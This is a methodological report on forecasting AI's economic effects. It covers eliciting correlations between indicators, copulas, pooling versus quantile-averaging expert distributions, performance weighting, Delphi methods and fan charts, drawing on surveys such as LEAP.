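A new generation of AI could also raise the total share of work hours that AI assists. Suppose chat assistants follow a logistic curve with a ceiling of 20% of work hours, a midpoint in 2027 and a speed of 0.8, and a later kind of AI, assisting different hours, follows the same curve eight years later. In 2031 the total would be 20%, and its growth would have slowed from four percentage points a year to just over one. Adoption would appear close to its ceiling, although half of its growth would be still to come.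 Experts who expect something like this should forecast each generation separately, or skip the curve and give levels for more dates.

Growing intensity of use causes a similar error. *AI Use at Work Rises* (Kemp) reported Gallup's figures for August 2025, when 45% of employees used AI at least a few times a year and 10% used it daily. By August 2026, those shares had risen to 53% and 16%. The first could level off within a few years while the second is still rising. Daily use has plenty of room to grow, because people who use AI mostly don't use it for long. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that more than two-thirds used AI regularly, but that average use was only 1.5 hours a week.

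The work-hours indicator depends on how many people use generative AI and how much they use it. In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of employed adults had used it for work in the past week, and it assisted 6.3% of all work hours. If weekly users work average hours, AI assists about 16% of their time (6.3 / 39.2), up from 14.5% in late 2024. So far, growth in the number of users accounts for about three-quarters of the rise in assisted hours. But if every employed adult used AI as much as today's weekly users do, it would assist about 16% of work hours, less than the 18% that LEAP's median expert expects in 2030.

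A surveyor can therefore replace the single question about the ceiling with two easier ones: what is the highest share of workers who will ever use AI in a given week, and what is the highest share of those workers' hours that it will assist? Ceilings of 75% and 40% multiply to 30%, the ceiling of the lowest curve in the worked example. A ceiling of 100% would require every worker to use AI during every hour of work, which few experts would accept if it were put that way. The two shares may also reach their ceilings decades apart. If weekly use levelled off at 80% of workers in 2035 while the assisted share of their hours continued to rise, from 16% to 40%, assisted hours would still climb from 13% to 32% of the total.

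## Eliciting how several indicators move together

Splitting AI use at work into the share of workers who use it and the share of their hours it assists makes the questions easier, but two separate forecasts are not enough when an expert is unsure of both shares, because they don't show which values would occur together. Suppose the expert thinks the first share will peak at either 60% or 90%, and the second at either 20% or 60%. If the two high values occur together, and so do the two low values, AI will end up assisting either 12% or 54% of work hours. If the high value of each share occurs with the low value of the other, the result will be 18% or 36%.

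The same gap matters when a government wants to know how bad several problems could be at once. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median economist expects that in 2030 generative AI will assist 10.1% of US work hours, unemployment will be 5.0%, and the richest tenth of households will own 73.2% of the wealth. Those medians don't show how likely all three are to turn out higher than expected.

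If the three indicators are independent, the chance that all of them exceed their medians is 0.5³, or 12.5%. A *correlation* measures how closely two quantities move together, from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 to 1 (exactly together). If each pair has a correlation of 0.7 and the three follow a joint normal distribution, the chance is

1/8 + 3 arcsin(0.7) / 4π ≈ 31%

with the angle in radians. So the same three forecasts can describe a risk of one in eight or nearly one in three.

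### Questions about a pair

A surveyor can ask for the correlation outright, or ask something easier to picture and convert the answer. For AI use and economic growth, the questions might be:

| Type | Question | Answer implying a correlation of about 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | What is the correlation between the two? | 0.7 |
| Same side | What is the chance that both turn out above your medians, or both below? | 75% |
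| Conditional probability | If AI use is above your median, what is the chance that growth is too? | 75% |
| Revised median | If AI use turns out at your 90% quantile, what is your new median for growth? | 3.6% (for someone whose median was 2.5% and whose 90% quantile was 4.0%) |
| Verbal strength | How strong is the link, from 1 (very strongly negative) to 7 (very strongly positive)? | 6 |

Under a joint normal distribution, an answer s to the same-side question converts to a correlation r by

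r = sin(π(s − 1/2))

An answer of 75% converts to a correlation of sin(π/4), or 0.71. The conversion is steep near 50%, where an answer of 50% means no correlation and 60% means 0.31, so an expert who rounds to the nearest ten points can easily turn a weak correlation into a moderate one or into none.

The same-side and conditional questions have the same correct answer for any distribution, because two indicators are exactly as likely to both be above their medians as to both be below them. People may still answer the two questions differently.

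If growth follows a normal curve, the expert's revised median for growth should be above 2.5% by a fraction of the distance to 4.0% equal to the correlation, so an answer of 3.25% implies a correlation of 0.5. Clemen and Reilly (1999), in *Correlations and Copulas for Decision and Risk Analysis*, point out that the expert has to understand regression toward the mean. An unusually high value of one indicator should normally go with a less unusual value of the other. An expert who moves growth all the way to 4.0% is claiming that the two are perfectly correlated.

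Clemen and Reilly also describe a question about two random draws from a population, such as how likely one man is to be shorter than another, given that he weighs less. This works for heights and weights because there are many men to compare, but there is only one US economy in 2030. Comparing two countries would answer a different question. Countries that use a lot of AI may have low unemployment because they are rich, but an unexpected surge in AI use within one country could raise unemployment there.

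### Which questions people answer best

*Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) compared six methods of eliciting dependence in two experiments. Asking people directly for the correlation did best. It was more accurate than the other methods, people found it easier, and their answers varied less. Unlike some of the others, it was also not prone to mathematically inconsistent answers.

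*Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017) reviews this and later work. The participants in that comparison were MBA students with some statistical training, who judged pairs such as height and weight, or two stocks. Asking for the chance that both quantities fall in the same low or high part of their ranges was the least accurate method, and often implied impossible correlations. Conditional probabilities came fourth of the six for accuracy and were among the worst for consistency. They are nevertheless popular in the 53 case studies that Werner and colleagues found, largely because the most common type of model uses them as inputs. The verbal scale did a little surprisingly well for such a crude tool. The same-side question was not among the six, but Werner and colleagues think it deserves more attention.

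They describe a different comparison, by Revie, Bedford and Walls, in which a version of the revised median was the most accurate method tested and produced no inconsistent answers. In this version, people learned the exact value of one quantity and gave 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for the other.

The best method may therefore depend on the task, and no method is very precise. Clemen and Reilly asked 58 business students about three pairs of financial returns whose true correlations were 0.95, 0.74 and 0.17. The average direct estimates were 0.81, 0.62 and 0.25. As a group, the students ranked the pairs correctly but underestimated the two stronger correlations. Individual errors averaged about 0.25 with each of the three methods tested.

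These tests also used quantities with plenty of past data. Nobody has seen decades of figures on AI use and unemployment, so experts on AI will probably do worse. For a mixed panel like LEAP, whose members don't all use statistics daily, the same-side question looks like a sensible start. The software could then show the revised median that the answer implies and let the expert change either the answer or the median. Economists could give the correlation directly.

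Averaging several answers helps too. Winkler and Clemen (2004), in *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods*, found much greater gains from adding experts than from adding methods. An organizer with limited survey time should therefore ask many experts one question rather than ask a few experts several versions of it. The number of pairs is a bigger constraint, since three indicators form three pairs but ten form 45.

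### From separate forecasts to joint outcomes

A *copula* describes how the percentiles of several quantities are related. It might specify how often unemployment is in the top tenth of its distribution when AI use is in the top tenth of its own, but not the level of either. Sklar proved in 1959 that any joint distribution can be split into the separate distributions and a copula, so an analyst can leave an expert's individual forecasts unchanged and add the relationships between them afterward.

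The *normal copula* takes its links from the joint normal distribution but lets each indicator keep a distribution of any shape. Clemen and Reilly's procedure for using it runs as follows:

1. Fit a curve to the expert's quantiles for each indicator.
2. Convert the expert's answer about each pair into a correlation.
3. Check that the correlations can all hold at once.
4. Have a computer draw one value per indicator from a joint normal distribution with those correlations.
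5. Turn each value into a percentile, and look up that percentile on the indicator's own curve.
6. Repeat the last two steps thousands of times, and count how often the outcome of interest occurs.

Suppose the computer draws 1.0 for AI use and 0.5 for growth. These are the 84th and 69th percentiles of a standard normal curve. The 84th percentile is 38% on the log-odds curve fitted earlier to LEAP's forecasts of work hours, and the 69th percentile is 3.1% on a normal curve with the economists' quantiles for growth. So in this simulated 2030, AI assists 38% of work hours and the economy has been growing by 3.1% a year.

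The check in the third step catches contradictions that are hard to notice one pair at a time. For example, an expert might give a 90% chance that AI use and growth land on the same side of their medians, and 90% for growth and wealth concentration. AI use and wealth concentration can land on opposite sides only if one of those pairs does too, which has at most a 20% chance. The third answer must therefore be at least 80%, and an answer of 60% contradicts the other two. With more indicators, software checks that the table of correlations is *positive definite*, which means that every weighted sum of the indicators has a positive variance. When Clemen and Reilly moved four correlations in an example up or down by 0.25 in every combination, five of the 81 resulting tables failed. Software can adjust a failed table until it passes, but the expert may not agree with the result, so it is better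 to show them the conflict.

The example was an airline owner deciding whether to buy a used aircraft. Including the correlations left the expected profit almost unchanged, at about $12,400, but reduced the standard deviation of profit from $23,628 to $20,206. Some of the risks partly offset each other, so a simulation that treated them as independent made the purchase look riskier than it was. With AI use, unemployment and wealth concentration, ignoring the correlations could instead make a bad combination look too unlikely.

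### How much depends on the normal copula

The 31% figure is fairly robust to the choice of copula. With three indicators, either all three pairs are on the same side of their medians or exactly one pair is. The three same-side probabilities therefore add up to one plus twice the chance that all three indicators agree. If each answer is 75%, the chance that all three agree is (2.25 − 1) / 2, or 62.5%, under any copula. The normal copula splits this equally between "all high" and "all low", which gives 31% for each. Other copulas could put the chance of "all high" anywhere from 25% to 37.5%.

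Extremes are much less secure. Suppose that half of the time a common cause, such as a breakthrough in AI, puts two indicators at the same percentile, and the rest of the time they are unrelated. This rule also gives a same-side probability of 75%, but the two copulas differ further out:

| If one indicator exceeds its... | Chance the other exceeds its own, normal copula | Chance the other exceeds its own, common cause |
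|---|---|---|
| median | 75% | 75% |
| 90% quantile | 47% | 55% |
| 99% quantile | 27% | about 50% |

Under the normal copula, the link between variables' extreme values weakens as those values get more extreme. Werner and colleagues criticize the financial industry for relying on it so widely before the 2008 crash. They describe a method in which actuaries judged how likely one extremely bad outcome was, given another, by considering the causes that could produce both. The method's developers report that the actuaries found it easy.

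A panel of AI experts could answer a similar question, but they are unlikely to distinguish 47% from 55%, and their judgments about one-in-a-hundred outcomes are even less reliable. The analyst should report joint extremes under at least two copulas and state the difference.

### The same indicator on several dates

An expert who gives quantiles for 2027, 2030 and 2040 has made three separate forecasts, and the link between dates is missing in the same way. Suppose an expert considers four futures equally likely for the share of work hours that AI assists. Here are two sets of four:

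| Future | Steady growth: 2027, 2030, 2040 | Jumps and stalls: 2027, 2030, 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6%, 10%, 15% | 6%, 32%, 60% |
| 2 | 8%, 15%, 30% | 8%, 10%, 45% |
| 3 | 9%, 22%, 45% | 9%, 15%, 15% |
| 4 | 12%, 32%, 60% | 12%, 22%, 30% |

Both sets have the same four values at each date, so every quantile is the same. But the share never triples between 2027 and 2030 in the first set, where growth is steady, while in the second, where it jumps, there is a 25% chance that the share more than quintuples. A share of 6% in 2027 also implies the lowest value in 2040 in the first set but the highest in the second. A company deciding how quickly it might have to retrain its staff needs to know which set the expert has in mind.

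The questions about pairs also work here, with two dates in place of two indicators. The surveyor can ask, "If the share is 12% in 2027, what is your median for 2030?" An expert with the first set in mind would answer 32%, and one with the second would answer 22%. The surveyor can also ask directly for the chance that the share triples within three years. If the indicator is a record that cannot fall, the analyst should simulate the gains between dates instead of the levels, because a copula applied to the levels can produce paths that go down.

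*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* leaves a similar gap for economic growth. Its respondents forecast annual growth for 2025–2029 and 2045–2049, but not for the 15 years in between. The economists' median forecasts if AI progress is rapid are 3.3% and 3.5%. A straight line between them gives a US economy of $54.7 trillion in 2050, 25% larger than in their overall forecast. If growth instead averaged 6% in the 15 years between the two periods, the economy would reach about $79 trillion, which is also consistent with both medians.

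### What scenarios reveal about dependence

The same study is the best available source on how experts think AI progress and the economy are linked. Its final sample had 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and policy organizations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, and the survey took eight hours on average. Respondents made an overall forecast of each indicator, then forecast it again assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. On average, economists gave these scenarios chances of 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0%. Their median forecasts were:

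| Indicator | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work hours assisted by AI, 2030 | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% |
| Annual economic growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Unemployment, 2030 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Workers' share of economic output, 2030 | 55% | 54% | 52% |
| Work hours assisted by AI, 2050 | 25% | 44.7% | 62% |
| Unemployment, 2050 | 5.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Workers' share of economic output, 2050 | 52% | 50% | 45% |

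Faster progress goes with more AI use, faster growth, slightly higher unemployment, a smaller share of income for workers and more concentrated wealth. Unemployment rises so little partly because people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. Labor force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, falls much further. The economists' median for 2050 is 59.2% with slow progress and 55.0% with rapid progress. Questions about whether AI use and job losses will occur together should therefore cover participation as well as unemployment.

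The table gives the direction of the links between indicators, but the scenarios account for little of their strength. Suppose that under rapid progress each of three indicators has a 75% chance of exceeding its overall median. (For growth by 2030, the economists' pooled forecasts put this chance a little above 70%.) The overall chance is 50% by definition, so the chance in the other scenarios must be about 46%. If the indicators are independent within each scenario, the chance that all three exceed their medians is only 14%, compared with 12.5% if they were independent overall. The difference is small because rapid progress is unlikely.

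The study's breakdown of the uncertainty leads to the same conclusion. The difference between rapid progress and the other two scenarios accounts for 5.1% of the variance in economists' forecasts of growth by 2030 and 3.7% of the variance in their unemployment forecasts. That difference can therefore create a correlation between growth and unemployment of at most the square root of 0.051 × 0.037, or about 0.04.

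Nearly all the uncertainty lies within the scenarios, but respondents weren't asked how the indicators move together within a scenario. In the table, growth and unemployment both rise with AI progress, whereas in an ordinary recession growth falls while unemployment rises. If economists mostly had recessions in mind when they set their intervals, they expect the overall correlation between growth and unemployment to be negative.

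Comparing respondents with different beliefs about AI doesn't fill this gap, because it shows how forecasts vary between people, whereas a joint forecast needs to show how one person expects the indicators to vary together across possible futures. Economists who thought rapid progress more likely than their median colleague gave slightly higher forecasts of growth and lower forecasts of participation, but the two groups' distributions overlapped heavily. If one expert forecasts 10% of work hours and 5% unemployment, and another forecasts 20% and 7%, the two indicators look linked, yet both experts might think unemployment has nothing to do with AI. Conversely, experts who all gave the same medians might each believe the indicators are tightly linked.

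The comparison is more useful for finding out what economists disagree about. Disagreement about how AI progress affects the economy accounts for 16.1% of the total variance in forecasts of growth by 2030, while disagreement about the likelihood of rapid progress accounts for 0.3%. Most of the rest comes from each economist's own uncertainty. Some of the 16.1% could still be disagreement about AI, since two economists who assume "rapid progress" may picture quite different AI systems.

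Forecasts by scenario also allow a consistency check that separate forecasts don't. An expert who gives rapid progress a 30% chance and expects 8% growth if it happens can't also be nearly certain that growth will be between 2% and 3%. Depending on the question and date, between 11% and 21% of the economists' answers implied impossible distributions of this kind, and the researchers left them out of the breakdown. Some of these answers may have failed the check only because the fitted curves poorly matched the economists' beliefs.

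The study uses the 4.2-point difference in participation between scenarios to estimate that AI would eliminate about 10 million jobs by 2050 if progress is rapid. But it warns that worlds with rapid progress probably differ from slow ones in other ways too, so the difference doesn't isolate AI's effect. This caveat matters to someone deciding whether to slow AI down, but less to someone who only wants to know which problems are likely to arrive together, because a joint forecast doesn't depend on what causes the link.

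A future round could get most of the missing information by asking one more question about each pair of indicators: "Assuming rapid progress, what is the chance that AI use and unemployment both turn out above the medians you gave for that scenario, or both below?" The analyst would first draw a scenario using the expert's probabilities, then draw the indicators together from a copula for that scenario. Economists could then say that unemployment and growth move in opposite directions in ordinary times but rise together if AI progress is rapid, which a single correlation can't describe.

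## Combining the answers of many experts

A panel like LEAP gives an analyst hundreds of distributions for the same indicator, but most readers want one. There are two simple ways to average them. *Probability averaging* averages, for each value x, the experts' probabilities F(x) that the indicator will fall below x. *Quantile averaging* averages, for each probability p, the values Q(p) that the experts think the indicator will fall below with probability p.

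F(x) = [F₁(x) + … + Fₙ(x)] / n

Q(p) = [Q₁(p) + … + Qₙ(p)] / n

If each expert's F is drawn as a rising curve, with values on the horizontal axis, the first operation averages the curves vertically and the second averages them horizontally. Yu, Taylor and Meng use the terms "vertical" and "horizontal" in *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*. AI Impacts uses the first operation, which produces a *pooled distribution*, to combine its respondents' dates.

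### Two experts who disagree

Suppose two experts forecast the share of work hours that AI will assist in 2030. One gives a normal curve centered on 10% and the other a normal curve centered on 40%, each with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points.

| | Pooled distribution | Quantile average |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | two humps, at 10% and 40% | one hump, at 25% |
| Mean | 25% | 25% |
| Standard deviation | 15.3 points | 3 points |
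| 90% interval | 6% to 44% | 20% to 30% |
| Chance of a share between 20% and 30% | 0.04% | 90% |

The pool's variance is the average of the experts' variances plus the variance of their means, or 9 + 15² = 234. The quantile average leaves out the variance of the means, so it would be just as wide if the experts were centered on 24% and 26%.

A company that wants to know what to prepare for should use the pool. If one of the two experts is right and nobody knows which, the share will be near 10% or near 40%, but the quantile average puts 90% of its probability on a range that both experts consider nearly impossible. The quantile average describes the typical expert, showing the middle of opinion and how sure the experts are on average.

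Quantile averaging is also better for filling in a date between two forecasts by the same person. If an expert's curve is centered on 10% for 2027 and 40% for 2031, a curve with two humps would make no sense for 2029. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, recommends quantile averaging for this, though he opposes it for combining experts.

Unlike the pool, quantile averages also depend on the scale. The average of 10% and 40% is 25% on a linear scale but 20% on a logarithmic one, so an analyst who averages forecasts of revenue or compute has to choose a scale.

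### Which average is more accurate

The evidence conflicts on whether to average experts' probabilities or their quantiles. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, proved that the two averages always have the same mean and that the quantile average has the lower variance. In their comparison on forecasts of US growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, the quantile average did better whether the pool was too confident or not confident enough.

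Cooke found nearly the opposite in 49 studies from many fields, in which 530 experts answered questions whose true answers the organizers knew. He tested whether the true answers fell between the stated quantiles about as often as they should. Quantile averages failed this test at the 5% level in 28 studies, and pooled distributions failed in two. Averaging medians also gave worse point forecasts, with a typical error of 63% of the true value, compared with 43% for the median of the pooled distribution.

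The difference probably comes from the experts. Only 140 of Cooke's 530 experts passed the test individually, and in some studies their 90% intervals didn't even overlap. When experts disagree like this, a quantile average is still about as narrow as the individual answers, while a pool gets wider. Economists' inflation forecasts are usually much closer together.

Cooke's test is also lenient toward wide distributions. The studies typically had about ten test questions, and a pool whose 90% intervals contained all ten outcomes, with five on each side of the median, would pass easily. So his result is good evidence that quantile averages are often too narrow, but many of the pools could still have been too wide.

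The better kind of averaging may even differ within one distribution. In forecasts of COVID-19 deaths, Yu and colleagues found that each kind could be better for some quantiles and worse for others.

For AI indicators, the pool looks like the safer choice because experts' intervals tend to be too narrow and their forecasts are far apart, as in most of Cooke's studies.

### Why pooling good forecasts spoils their calibration

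Pooling has a cost when the individual forecasts are already well calibrated. Suppose an AI system has an even chance of passing some test, and two forecasters each have an independent clue that points the right way 80% of the time. Each of them says either 80% or 20%, and each is perfectly calibrated. When both say 80%, the average is 80% too. But two clues that agree are stronger evidence than one, and in those cases the system passes

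0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) ≈ 94%

of the time. The average is underconfident because it treats the second clue as a repetition of the first.

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that any weighted average of two or more different calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated. They propose correcting the average with a fitted curve, which in this example would have to turn 80% into 94%. Gneiting and Ranjan's *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) extends the argument to whole distributions, which tend to become more spread out when pooled.

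*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2024) shows that, for squared error and a family of related scores, the pool's error equals the experts' average error minus a measure of their disagreement. For the experts centered on 10% and 40%, the squared error of the pooled forecast, 25%, is exactly 225 less than the average of their squared errors, whatever the outcome. The pool's error is therefore always lower than the experts' average error, though not necessarily lower than the best expert's.

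If the experts judge their own accuracy correctly, their disagreement makes the pooled forecast underconfident by twice the amount of the disagreement, because it both widens the forecast and makes it more accurate. Krüger shows that quantile averaging doesn't preserve calibration either, though it comes closer under one common score.

*A framework for probabilistic weather forecast post-processing across models and lead times* uses quantile averaging because each model had already been calibrated and pooling made the result too wide. Nobody has calibrated the experts on AI, so the extra width from pooling partly makes up for their overprecision. It is unlikely to do so by the right amount, since it depends on how much the experts disagree.

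An analyst who thinks a pool is too wide can trim it by dropping the lowest and highest forecasts. *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* proposes this method, which reduces the variance and improves the calibration of a pool of diverse forecasters. Trimming is risky for AI forecasts because it removes the people who expect the most extreme change before anyone knows whether they are right.

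### LEAP's pooled distribution

Murphy and colleagues report the spread of LEAP's forecasts in three ways. For the share of work hours that AI assists in 2030, they are:

| Range | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 9% to 28% | the median expert's 25% quantile and the median expert's 75% quantile |
| 9% to 30% | the middle half of the experts' medians |
| 7.3% to 34.6% | the middle half of the pooled distribution |

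The first range mostly shows how unsure a typical expert is, and the second shows only how much the experts disagree. The pooled distribution includes both, so its middle half is over 40% wider than the first range. The pooled range is the one to use for judging what might happen, although Murphy and colleagues caution, citing Ranjan and Gneiting, that pooling isn't necessarily the most accurate way to combine the answers.

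To build the pool, they fit a curve to each expert's three quantiles and average the curves using the survey's weights. They use a beta distribution for shares, which have both a lower and an upper limit, and a gamma distribution for quantities with only one limit.

They then split the pool's variance into the two parts from the example above. The standard deviation for 2030 is 22 points, so the variance is 484. The experts' own uncertainty accounts for 53% of that (about 257), and disagreement between their means accounts for 47% (about 227). The corresponding standard deviations are about 16 points for a typical expert's uncertainty and about 15 points for the spread of the experts' means.

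The experts' own uncertainty accounted for 65% of the variance at the end of 2025, so disagreement becomes relatively more important further ahead. Across all of LEAP's quantile questions, the variance splits 49% to 51% between the two. For the share of new drug sales from AI-discovered drugs in 2030, disagreement accounts for 59%.

The split between experts' disagreement and each expert's own uncertainty gives a rough idea of what further work could achieve. If someone could identify the best-informed expert, the disagreement would no longer matter, but that expert would still be unsure. Some of the disagreement may not be about AI, because the work-hours question gave two inconsistent baselines and experts may have trusted different ones.

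### How the assumed curve changes the split

Variance depends heavily on the tails, and because LEAP collects only three quantiles, the tails depend on which curve is fitted to them. The three curves fitted earlier to the answers of one expert, who gave 9%, 18% and 28%, can serve as an example. We assume that the average expert's variance equals this expert's, and that the variance from disagreement stays at 227.

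| Curve | Expert's standard deviation | Share of variance from experts' own uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 14 points | 47% |
| Normal on the log-odds scale | 16 points | 52% |
| Lognormal | 26 points | 75% |

The lognormal figure is too high, since part of it comes from shares above 100%. But even the first two curves give different answers about which source of variance is larger. In practice, the choice of curve would also change the experts' means, and so how much the experts disagree. "Roughly half" is therefore a fair description of LEAP's result, but the difference between 53% and 47% means very little.

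More quantiles would make the split more reliable. In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, modeling teams gave 23 quantiles, from 1% to 99%, so the analysts could join them with straight lines. That is too many to ask of a person, but asking for five instead of LEAP's three would help.

### Giving better forecasters more weight

LEAP weights its experts to match the population it sampled from, while Cooke's method weights experts by their performance on calibration questions. These questions come from the experts' own field, and the organizer knows the answers or will soon know them. Each expert gets a score for *statistical accuracy*, from the test described above, and a score for *informativeness*, which is higher for narrower distributions. The product of the two scores determines the expert's weight in the pool.

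Suppose one expert scores 0.5 for accuracy and 1 for informativeness, and another scores 0.01 and 2. The products are 0.5 and 0.02, so the first expert gets 25 times the weight of the second, even though the second gave narrower intervals.

Performance weighting had the best combined score in 40 of the 49 studies, equal weighting in five and quantile averaging in four. The performance-weighted pools were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones and, on average, more accurate. Cooke acknowledges that this comparison favors performance weighting, because he judged the weights on the same questions he used to set them. He points to other work that tests the weights on new questions. He also invented the method, which is a reason to want tests by other people.

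According to Krüger, equal weights are best when the forecasters are equally accurate on average and each pair differs by the same expected amount. Few panels meet these conditions exactly. But he considers equal accuracy a plausible default when track records are short or forecasters come and go, and both are true of AI panels.

Short track records mostly reflect luck. If one expert's 50% intervals contain the outcome 50% of the time and a worse expert's contain it only 30% of the time, the worse expert still has about a one in four chance of capturing at least as many outcomes over ten independent questions. AI questions aren't independent, which makes short records even less informative. If progress is unexpectedly fast for two years, everyone who expected fast progress will look skilled on benchmarks, investment and adoption, and weights based on their records will mostly reward optimism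 about AI.

By mid-2025, only 38 questions from the 2022 tournament on existential risk had resolved, and AI was one of several subjects the tournament covered. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate on those questions, so the results give no reason to favor either group.

Weighting the public's forecasts by each person's past accuracy on other subjects would have changed them only a little. Murphy and colleagues had earlier accuracy scores for some members of the public, and the correlations between these scores and the same people's LEAP forecasts ranged from −0.2 to 0.27. More accurate people expected slightly less progress on drug discovery and self-driving cars, and slightly more on investment and AI companions.

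An organizer could build a record of experts' accuracy faster by asking about figures due in the next few weeks, such as the Census Bureau's next estimate of business AI use. Figures already published are unsuitable for an online panel because people can look them up. But experts who predict next month's figure well may not be as good at forecasting 2030. For now, equal weights are the sensible default, and any performance weights should stay close to equal until many more questions have resolved.

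### Letting experts see each other's answers

In the Delphi method, experts answer separately, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own answers. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous or forceful member to sway the rest. In SHELF, experts talk face to face, but only after each has privately given a probability distribution.

Experiments on the Delphi method have mostly had favorable results. Rowe and Wright reviewed them in 1999 and found that Delphi groups were more accurate than the plain average of individual answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. They found no consistent advantage over other structured group methods. In 2011, Lorenz and colleagues let 144 students revise factual estimates after seeing other people's. The estimates moved closer together and the students became more confident, but the group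 as a whole was no more accurate.

Krüger's equation explains how both results are possible. The pool's error is the average expert's error minus disagreement, so discussion helps only if it reduces the average expert's error by more than it reduces disagreement. Suppose the experts centered on 10% and 40% compromise on 25% without learning anything. Their average squared error and their disagreement both fall by 225, so the group's central forecast is no better than before. But the standard deviation of the pool drops from 15.3 points to 3. The pool is now the same as the quantile average, and it gives almost no probability to a share of 10% or 40%.

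If one expert instead tells the other about a survey they hadn't seen, the average can improve because both experts can now use that evidence. Organizers should circulate reasons and data along with the numbers, and ask people who revise their forecasts to say what changed their minds.

Discussion may not change many minds about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute ran its 2022 tournament partly to learn whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, as it explains in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Few participants changed their minds, despite prizes for persuading others.

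Too few long-range questions about AI indicators have resolved for anyone to know yet whether discussion makes the forecasts more accurate. A panel can prepare to test this with little effort by saving each expert's first answer and scoring it alongside the revised one. LEAP works like a mild version of Delphi, since it publishes its results and plans to repeat some questions every year. If the second year's forecasts are closer together, the experts may have learned the same facts or read the published medians.

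## Using fan charts to ask and to report

A panel that forecasts an indicator for several dates usually publishes its forecasts as a chart. A *fan chart* shows past values as a line, followed by shaded bands for the forecasts that widen further into the future. The Bank of England made the format famous with its inflation forecasts. A surveyor can also give experts a chart that shows only the past values and ask them to draw their forecasts on it.

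### Building one and reading it

Suppose an expert gives these quantiles for the share of US work hours that AI assists:

| Date | 25% quantile | Median | 75% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 7% | 8% | 10% |
| End of 2028 | 8% | 11% | 15% |
| End of 2030 | 9% | 18% | 28% |

The analyst plots the past values up to the latest one, 6.3%. From that point, the analyst draws one line through the 25% quantiles, one through the medians and one through the 75% quantiles, then shades the area between the outer two. On each of the three dates, the expert gives a 50% chance that the share is inside the shaded area, a 25% chance that it is above and a 25% chance that it is below.

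Parts of the chart come from the analyst. The band for the end of 2029 runs from 8.5% to 21.5% only because the analyst joined the dates on either side with straight lines. An outer 90% band requires the 5% and 95% quantiles, and if the expert hasn't given them, its edges depend on the analyst's choice of curve.

Each band's probability applies to each date separately, and the chance that the whole path stays inside the band is lower. For the expert above, the chance of being inside the 50% band on all three dates would be 12.5% if the dates were independent. It would reach 50% only if the share was always either inside the band on all three dates or outside it on all three.

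The more dates a fan covers, the less likely the whole path is to stay inside it. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, says the full width of the Bank's fan is expected to include "the realised path" 90 times out of 100. That figure applies to each quarter separately, and the fan covers twelve. If the errors in different quarters were independent, the whole path would stay inside only 28% of the time (0.9¹²). If errors instead built up as a random walk, with an equally large shock each quarter, the whole path would stay inside about 64% of the time.

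Steady growth and a series of jumps and stalls can produce the same fan chart, so the bands don't show what a single path looks like. The upper edge is also not a "fast scenario", because the indicator might be near the top of the band in 2027 and near the bottom in 2030.

### Thirty years at the Bank of England

Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, dates the Bank of England's first fan charts to 1992. In *The Bernanke Review*, a collection of economists' responses to his report, Aikman and Barwell date the charts' current form to February 1996. The charts covered inflation, economic growth and unemployment over the next three years.

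For each date, the Bank used a *two-piece normal distribution*, which joins the left half of one normal curve to the right half of another at their shared peak. With the peak at μ, a spread of σ₁ below it and a spread of σ₂ above it,

chance of a value above the peak = σ₂ / (σ₁ + σ₂)

mean = μ + √(2/π) × (σ₂ − σ₁)

If the most likely inflation rate is 2%, with a spread of 1 point below and 1.5 points above, the chance of inflation above 2% is 60%, the median is 2.3% and the mean is 2.4%. The Bank centered its fans on the most likely value, so a reader who mistook the center for the median would have put the chance of inflation above 2% at 50%.

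The Bank's nine-member Monetary Policy Committee chose all three numbers with help from the staff. The center was the committee's "best collective judgement". The starting point for the overall spread was the Bank's forecast errors since 2004, with less weight on those from 2020. Members could widen or narrow this spread but rarely did. They changed the skew (the difference between the two spreads) more often, and in recent years they gave inflation a considerable upward skew. Judgments from one quarter carried over to the next unless someone revised them.

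The charts' record is mixed. *Chi-squared tests of interval and density forecasts*, the first evaluation of them, found that they "fan out too quickly", so the bands for later dates were too wide. It also found the committee too concerned about high inflation. Most experts give ranges that are too narrow. The Bank may have erred the other way because it started from past forecast errors and not from how sure people felt. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* (Aikman, Bidder and colleagues, 2025) found the inflation fans relatively well calibrated and the growth fans less so. A statistical method that estimates each quantile separately did better in some respects, especially in the tails.

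Bernanke recommended eliminating the fan charts. He found that the committee changed their width and skew with little or no explicit basis in data, which he thought gave a false sense of precision. The committee also adjusted each chart without systematically working out what the change implied for the others, although higher inflation risk, for example, should affect the outlook for unemployment. Most of the journalists and market participants he interviewed thought the charts had little value for communication, and the media rarely showed them. He suggested instead publishing the record of past forecast errors, a discussion of risks and some alternative scenarios.

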